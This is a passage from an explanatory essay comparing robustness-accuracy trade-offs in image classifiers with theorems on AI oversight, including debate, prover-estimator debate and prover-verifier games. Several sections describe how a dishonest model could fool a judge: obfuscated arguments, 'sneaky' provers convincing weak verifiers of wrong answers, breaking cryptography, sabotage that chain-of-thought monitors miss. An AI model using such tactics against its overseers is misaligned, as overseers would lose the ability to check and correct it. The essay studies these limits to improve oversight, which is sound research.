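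Labels are expensive, so Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images. In their method, robust self-training, an ordinary classifier labels the extra images, and a second classifier then trains robustly on all the images.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
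| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images improved both of the robust classifier's scores. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points when neither classifier had the extra images and by 4.6 points when both did, so the loss shrank by about two fifths.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider the case of unlimited data and classifiers whose boundary between two classes can take any shape. They prove that the boundary of the most robust classifier is within a constant times *ε* of the most accurate classifier's boundary if the latter is smooth, and within a constant times √*ε* if it has corners. They assume, among other things, that the density of each class varies continuously.

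Morris and colleagues describe the earlier theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier. The two theorems are compatible because the strong feature in the earlier one takes only two values, which violates the new theorem's assumption of continuity. A small shift of the boundary can also change many answers if many examples are near it. The new theorem is of little practical help with real images, because its version for finite data requires more than 10^6,900 images for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 colour values each, under the usual attack.

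### A ceiling on the score

Adding data and computation may not be enough if some attacked images no longer have a right answer. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated this by training classifiers with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the loss as

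*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of images, and *E* is again the loss that scaling cannot remove. *B* and *E* also depended on the quality of the synthetic images. The formula accurately predicted the loss on two sets of synthetic images that the researchers had left out of the fit.

They used the fitted laws to choose efficient training settings. Their best model reached 93.7 per cent standard accuracy and 73.7 per cent robust accuracy, about 3 points above the previous record for robust accuracy. But the formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ floating-point operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best model.

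To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked test images that the best model got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly matched its label. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the human raters chose the same wrong label as the model. Assuming people would correctly label every image the model got right, their average score on the whole test would be 90.5 per cent.

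This is close to the predicted ceiling, but both figures are rough. The ceiling comes from extrapolating the formula across almost nine orders of magnitude of computation, and the human score comes from a few raters, all from the research team. The attacks were also designed to fool the model, so attacks designed to fool people might lower the human score.

The invalid images also confirm that measuring separation in a sample can overstate the true separation between classes. Some attacked images seem to cross from one class to another after a change of 0.031. That would be impossible if every possible image of a horse were at least 0.212 from every possible image of a dog, as the collected images are.

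The model's robust accuracy is 26.3 points below a perfect score. With a ceiling of 90.5 per cent, about 9.5 of those points come from the test itself, since people miss them too, and the other 16.8 come from the limits of present techniques. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, the model's score rose to 79.5 per cent and the human estimate to 96.5, which leaves nearly the same gap of 17 points.

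A ceiling alone does not establish a trade-off, though. If one classifier could reach 99 per cent standard accuracy and 90 per cent robust accuracy, developers would not have to sacrifice one for the other, even though neither score was perfect. To measure the trade-off, we need to know how much standard accuracy the robust models lose.

### Where results stand in 2026

Researchers usually leave that figure out, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where Bunzel found an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, models made robust to a weaker kind of attack lost 4.0 points.

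These comparisons match architecture but not computation or data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models were trained on extra data. At equal computation and data, the loss in accuracy would probably be larger.

Both accuracy and robustness have nevertheless improved a lot. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has a standard accuracy of 93.6 per cent and a robust accuracy of 75.3 per cent. The 2018 model of Tsipras and colleagues scored 79.6 and 41.9 per cent against changes of the same size. The newer model is larger, but it also faced a stronger set of attacks. The gains of 14 points in standard accuracy and 33 in robust accuracy show that the 2018 figures were not the limit. But the best ordinary model has a standard accuracy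 of 99.5 per cent, so no one has removed the trade-off on this benchmark.

Progress on the main leaderboard has also slowed. Bunzel reports that its newest model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the model by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. The two candidates for the record differ by less than 2 points. The slowdown could mean that current methods are near their limit, or that researchers have moved on to other problems.

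Scale alone does not seem to be enough to make image classifiers robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, attacks succeeded 3.2 per cent less often with ten times as much data and 13.4 per cent less often with a model ten times as large. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected collections resisted attacks better than others trained on far more images.

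In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) suggest why networks remain so fragile. They estimated the number of dimensions (independent ways) in which an image can vary while a network stays confident that it shows a given object, such as a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 20. The network's "cat" images, most of which look like noise to a person, therefore fill so much of the space of possible images that any picture is close to one. Across 18 networks, those with fewer dimensions were more robust, but even the best had far more than real photographs do. If this explanation is right, much of the remaining gap comes from how networks learn rather than from the images.

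### Using the same checks on oversight

Theorems about oversight also depend on premises, mostly about the overseer, and researchers can test those premises on real systems. The test has to be able to fail, so before trusting it, they should run it on artificial data for which the theorem is known to hold. This check is needed because the separation test for image classifiers gives the same result on such data as on real photographs.

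The effect of data and computation is easier to study, since developers could measure the oversight tax at several scales, as they could for sparse models. The scales would have to span a wide range, because the accuracy lost by making a classifier robust seems to rise with scale before it falls.

To tell whether a monitor has reached a ceiling or could improve with better technique, researchers could examine its failures, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for their classifier. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought catches 70 of 100 sabotaged runs. Experts who know what happened then read the other 30 and find evidence of sabotage in 10. The ceiling for monitors that read only that text would be 80, because the remaining 20 runs left no evidence there. Developers might still raise the ceiling by changing how the model reasons or by giving the monitor more information.

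The comparison with oversight fails mainly because oversight has no agreed equivalent to robust accuracy. Robust accuracy has a formal definition, with a fixed set of allowed changes and a known label for every image, so researchers can compare a classifier from 2018 with one from 2024, though even that definition turned out to be flawed for about 7 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images. Without an agreed definition for oversight, an apparent shift in the frontier could come from a change in the tests, the monitor or the scoring rule.

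Robustness researchers also have human vision as an example of a system that is both accurate and robust. Nobody has a comparable example of reliable oversight of a system more capable than any person, so a long run of failures in oversight research would be harder to interpret. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that aligning AI systems may be harder than making image classifiers robust, because AI systems have to behave well across a huge range of text as well as images.

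## Weak judges and strong provers: what proofs say about oversight

A theorem about oversight could cover every model anyone might build, whereas the image-classifier theorem covers only one invented distribution of data. The best-known oversight theorems are encouraging because they describe procedures that let a weak judge check much stronger systems. Others set a minimum amount of work for checking or reaching agreement, but that amount depends mostly on the task, not on the model's capability.

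### How debate extends a judge's reach

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. To find out which problems debate could settle in principle, they replaced the human with a fast computer program.

The answer involves three classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains those that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. NP contains those where a computer can check a proof that the answer is yes in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponential time. A polynomial-time judge can settle problems in P alone, and a judge who reads one model's proof can settle those in NP. Irving and colleagues proved that a debate lets the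 same judge settle every problem in PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly.

For example, suppose the first debater, Alice, claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6. Alice must also give a count for each half, and says 4 for 1 to 8 and 3 for 9 to 16. The second count is too high, so the other debater, Bob, picks that half. Alice now has to divide the 3 between 9 to 12 and 13 to 16, and at least one of the new counts must be wrong. Bob keeps picking a wrong count, and after four rounds Alice has to claim, say, that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that one number. A debate about all the numbers up to a trillion would take about 40 rounds.

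The same halving works for any computation with limited memory. Alice states what the memory would contain halfway through, Bob says which half has the error, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. The memory has to be limited because Alice writes out its contents in every round.

In this theorem, the judge's task does not get harder as the debaters get stronger. But Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. It also requires that the judge is never wrong about the final step and that Bob can always find the false half. For large numbers, an honest Bob might need exponentially many steps to find it.

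### Limiting the honest side's work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the honest debater's need for unlimited computation. They also let the task depend on human judgement, as drafting a contract does, and modelled that judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. If the task takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps to beat even a dishonest debater with unlimited computation, and the judge consults people a fixed number of times, however large *T* is.

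In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice is honest, Bob has no wrong step to point to. If she is dishonest, Bob can find an error by redoing the work.

A fixed number of consultations can still be large. When people's answers vary, the judge has to estimate how many would agree with Alice about the disputed step. *K* measures how much a small change in people's answers can affect the final result. The published protocol requires about 20 million judgements when *K* = 1 and about 2 billion when *K* = 10. Theorists rarely try to keep such constants small, so a practical version might need far fewer judgements.

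In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits the judge must read when the debaters are all-powerful and the answers are exact. For a computation that a circuit of *S* logic gates can do, log₂ *S* + 3 bits are enough. That is 43 bits for about a trillion gates and 44 for twice as many. They also proved that if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. Oversight therefore gets harder as tasks grow, but making the input a thousand times longer raises this minimum by only about 10 bits.

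The 2023 theorem covers only tasks whose every step a person could check, given enough time. The paper acknowledges that very powerful systems may do work that can't be written out as a checkable record of manageable length. For such work, the theorem neither guarantees that oversight succeeds nor shows that it fails.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so a developer might prefer to let Alice summarise and have Bob challenge only the doubtful parts. This creates the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a number is the product of two large random primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. Bob can quickly show that it isn't, using a test that does not reveal the factors. But Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, and Bob has to say which, although Alice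 doesn't know either. He would have to factor the number to find out, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) report that such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments. Their solution changes Bob's job to estimating how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true. Alice earns points by picking an estimate and saying correctly whether it is too high or too low. The debate then continues on the subclaim she picked, and human judgement settles the last subclaim.

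Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob can be certain that the argument fails while giving each subclaim only a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will usually pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is off by 0.1. If Alice obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscating. According to the theorem, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average gain from dishonesty small and doesn't need much more computation than hers.

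An honest Alice can win only with a stable argument. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* = 1/0.25 = 4. If ten subclaims all have to be true, *ρ* is 10, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each can add up to a 10 per cent chance that the conclusion is wrong.

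Unstable arguments quickly become computationally demanding to judge. An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. At a depth of 3, that is 1/256 for *ρ* = 4 and 1/10,000 for *ρ* = 10. Bob's estimates have to be accurate enough to distinguish a reward that small from error, and the bound on Bob's work grows with the square of the accuracy. Raising *ρ* from 4 to 10 therefore multiplies the bound by about 1,500. The bound also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion when there are ten.

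This protocol rejects a true answer if the only arguments for it are delicate. That is an oversight tax, and it could be large in mathematics or programming, where a single wrong line can ruin the result. The theorem does not show that every protocol must have this tax.

The first version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed it, and the revised paper of July 2026 lists them as authors.

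### Questioning a single model

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They study a judge who questions only one model. According to them, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no such procedure can work efficiently for every task that relies on human judgement. For example, a task might combine a million judgements so that changing any one reverses the answer. A dishonest model needs to falsify only one, so the judge would have to check nearly all of them.

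This is an impossibility result, and the judge's work grows with the size of the task. But the result applies only when the judge has one model and the task is fragile. With a second debater, the judge can check just the judgement that the opponent disputes.

Chen, Kalai and Xi keep the single model but assume that the task is robust, meaning the answer changes only if more than a small fraction of the judgements change. If that fraction is 1 per cent, a dishonest model has to falsify more than 10,000 of the million judgements to change the answer. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of these more than 95 per cent of the time. The actual protocols are more complicated, because later questions can depend on earlier answers and the model may lie about which questions arose.

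The most efficient of these protocols are secure only against models that run in polynomial time, and they rely on cryptography that nobody has proved secure. A more capable model could therefore be harder to oversee if it broke the cryptography. The judge could then switch to one of the less efficient protocols, which are secure even against models with unlimited computing power.

### The cost of agreement

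Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asked how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree about objectives. A later version, Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), considers *N* agents, some human and some artificial, and *M* objectives. The agents have to agree on the expected value of each objective to within *ε*, with a probability above 1 − *δ*. In the worst case, any procedure needs at least about

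*M* · *N*² · log(1/*ε*)

bits of communication, leaving out a constant factor. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

The bound is often small in absolute terms. With ten objectives, five agents and a tolerance of 0.01, it is about 1,700 bits, or roughly 200 bytes. With a thousand objectives and a hundred agents, it is about 8 megabytes. It becomes impractically large only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous, for instance if every possible situation needs its own objective.

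Nayebi proved a higher bound for procedures in which the agents first reconcile their initial beliefs and no single message changes those beliefs abruptly. The bound is about *MN*²(*Dν* + log(1/*ε*)), where *D* is the number of possible situations and *ν* measures how far apart the initial beliefs are. With ten objectives, five agents, a billion situations and *ν* = 0.5, it comes to about 16 gigabytes.

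Capability does not appear in either formula, so Nayebi's bounds do not directly increase with it. They hold even for agents with unlimited computation. In this framework, limits on computation make agreement harder, so a more capable AI system should get closer to the minimum. Capability could raise the minimum indirectly if people gave more capable systems more objectives and a wider range of situations to deal with.

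Agreement is also a poor substitute for oversight. Nayebi's model doesn't include agents that deliberately misreport their beliefs, the behavior an overseer would most want to detect. The agents it does include could all agree and still be wrong.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Nayebi proves that agreement is this hard to reach for some objectives and initial beliefs, but not that these include the objectives people care about. Establishing a lawlike trade-off in everyday use would require a bound for typical tasks.

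To obfuscate an argument, a dishonest debater needs a way to produce hard problems on demand, so worst-case hardness isn't enough. Factoring is dangerous because multiplying two large random primes seems to produce a hard problem nearly every time.

A guarantee in favour of oversight is more reassuring if it covers the worst case. The main theorems of the 2023 paper cover every question, while the limit on a dishonest Alice in prover-estimator debate is an average over questions. In one form of that result, a successfully trained Alice answers correctly with a probability of at least 1 − 5*ε*. If *ε* is 0.01, up to 5 per cent of the answers could be wrong, and those could be the most important ones.

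### Proofs that rest on a conjecture

Many hardness results have the form "if this conjecture is true, then that problem is hard". A large number lost their support at once when OpenAI's model refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^*n* steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's new algorithm takes roughly

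2^(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))

steps, leaving out constants. The factor multiplying *n* in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so it eventually drops below any fixed *c*. It does so very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, it is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 10³⁰.

According to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), hundreds of studies in computer science and biology rely on the hypothesis. One result used it to show that no algorithm for finding *k* people in a network who all know each other could be much faster than trying every group. These "if–then" results are still true, but they no longer give us a reason to believe the problems are hard. Some may be easier than theorists thought, and others may be hard for a different reason.

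The evidence for such conjectures is partly a record of failed attempts to disprove them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints notes from two years earlier on why theorists believed several of them. For P ≠ NP, the notes give a further reason, which is that a fast algorithm for one of the hardest problems in NP would solve all the others too. For the conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, they give only failed attempts and personal opinion. Theorists also disagreed about the exponential time hypothesis, which Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field, had publicly doubted.

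If somebody had proved that detecting a certain kind of sabotage takes exponential time under this hypothesis, the result would have looked like strong evidence for a lawlike trade-off until October. None of the oversight results above assumed the hypothesis, but some depend on other conjectures:

| Result | Unproved mathematical assumption |
|---|---|
| Debate lets a polynomial-time judge settle any PSPACE problem | None |
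| Debate lets that judge settle more than it could alone | P differs from PSPACE |
| An honest debater can win with limited computation | None |
| The judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits | None |
| Obfuscation by factoring defeats an honest debater | Factoring is hard |
| Prover-estimator debate limits the gain from dishonesty | None |
| No single-model procedure works for every task with human judgement | None |
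| The cheapest single-model protocols are secure | The cryptography is secure |
| Agreement can require about *MN*² log(1/*ε*) bits | None |

The debate theorem in the second row is proved, but if P equals PSPACE, the judge could solve the same problems without debaters.

New algorithms could strengthen or weaken oversight. A fast way to factor numbers would let an honest Bob expose Alice's flaw, while a method that broke the cryptography would let a single dishonest model fool its judge.

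The table leaves out premises about the world, such as that human judges answer the final question correctly or that their errors are random.

### The legibility tax in school mathematics

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried a related game on grade-school math problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a written solution was correct. They trained a stronger model, the prover, in two roles. The "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover earned it for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

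This made the helpful prover's solutions easier to check, but the model was less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer. This difference in accuracy is the legibility tax. As an invented example, suppose training for correctness alone raises accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, while training for solutions that are also checkable raises it to 70. The tax is then 10 points, or half of the possible gain, though the checkable model is still more accurate than the original.

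Every school mathematics problem has a short solution that a person can follow, so a model can be both accurate and easy to check. The trade-off between the two therefore probably comes from the training method rather than a law.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose a different method that follows from this diagnosis. They first train a solver only for correctness. A second model, the translator, then learns to rewrite the solver's solution so that a weaker system can check it, without changing the answer. Since checkability no longer affects the solver's training, it cannot make the solver less accurate. They show that, at the game's equilibria, the translator's solutions are faithful to the solver's and checkable.

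A translator that works well would refute the claim that checkable answers must be less accurate on these problems, though the developer would have to train and run a second model. The translator's proof would not show how the solver found its answer, because the translator could write a clean proof even if the solver had recognised the problem from its training data. That is fine for an overseer who only needs to know whether the answer is right, but not for one who wants to know how the solver will behave on other tasks. Harder problems would be a better test, because some right answers may have no explanation that a weak checker can follow.

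### What a theorem would have to establish

A theorem that established a lawlike trade-off would have to cover every procedure an overseer could use on a given budget. It would also have to show that the lowest error rate any of them can achieve on typical tasks rises with the model's capability.

The overseer in such a theorem would have to resemble a real one. Real overseers make systematic mistakes, and the 2023 paper left open how debate performs when the judge is wrong about some set of questions. Real overseers can also get help from other models, inspect a model's internal values and test it repeatedly. A bound for a judge who only reads text would not apply to an overseer who does all of this.

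People would also have to accept its definition of oversight. The debate theorems are about whether an answer is right, and Nayebi's are about whether agents agree. Neither set covers whether an overseer can tell that a model is behaving well only because it is being tested.

Finally, the bound would have to get worse with capability itself. The log₂ *n*-bit minimum and the single-model impossibility result both get worse with the size of the task, so a weak model doing the same task would be just as hard to check. A theorem would have to hold the task fixed and make only the model more capable.

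For some tasks, the 2023 debate theorem already rules out a proof that oversight gets harder with capability. If a person could check every step, and an honest opponent can redo the work, a dishonest model gains nothing from unlimited computation. Such a proof would therefore have to concern work that leaves no record people could check, or situations in which the overseer has no honest model capable enough to redo the work.
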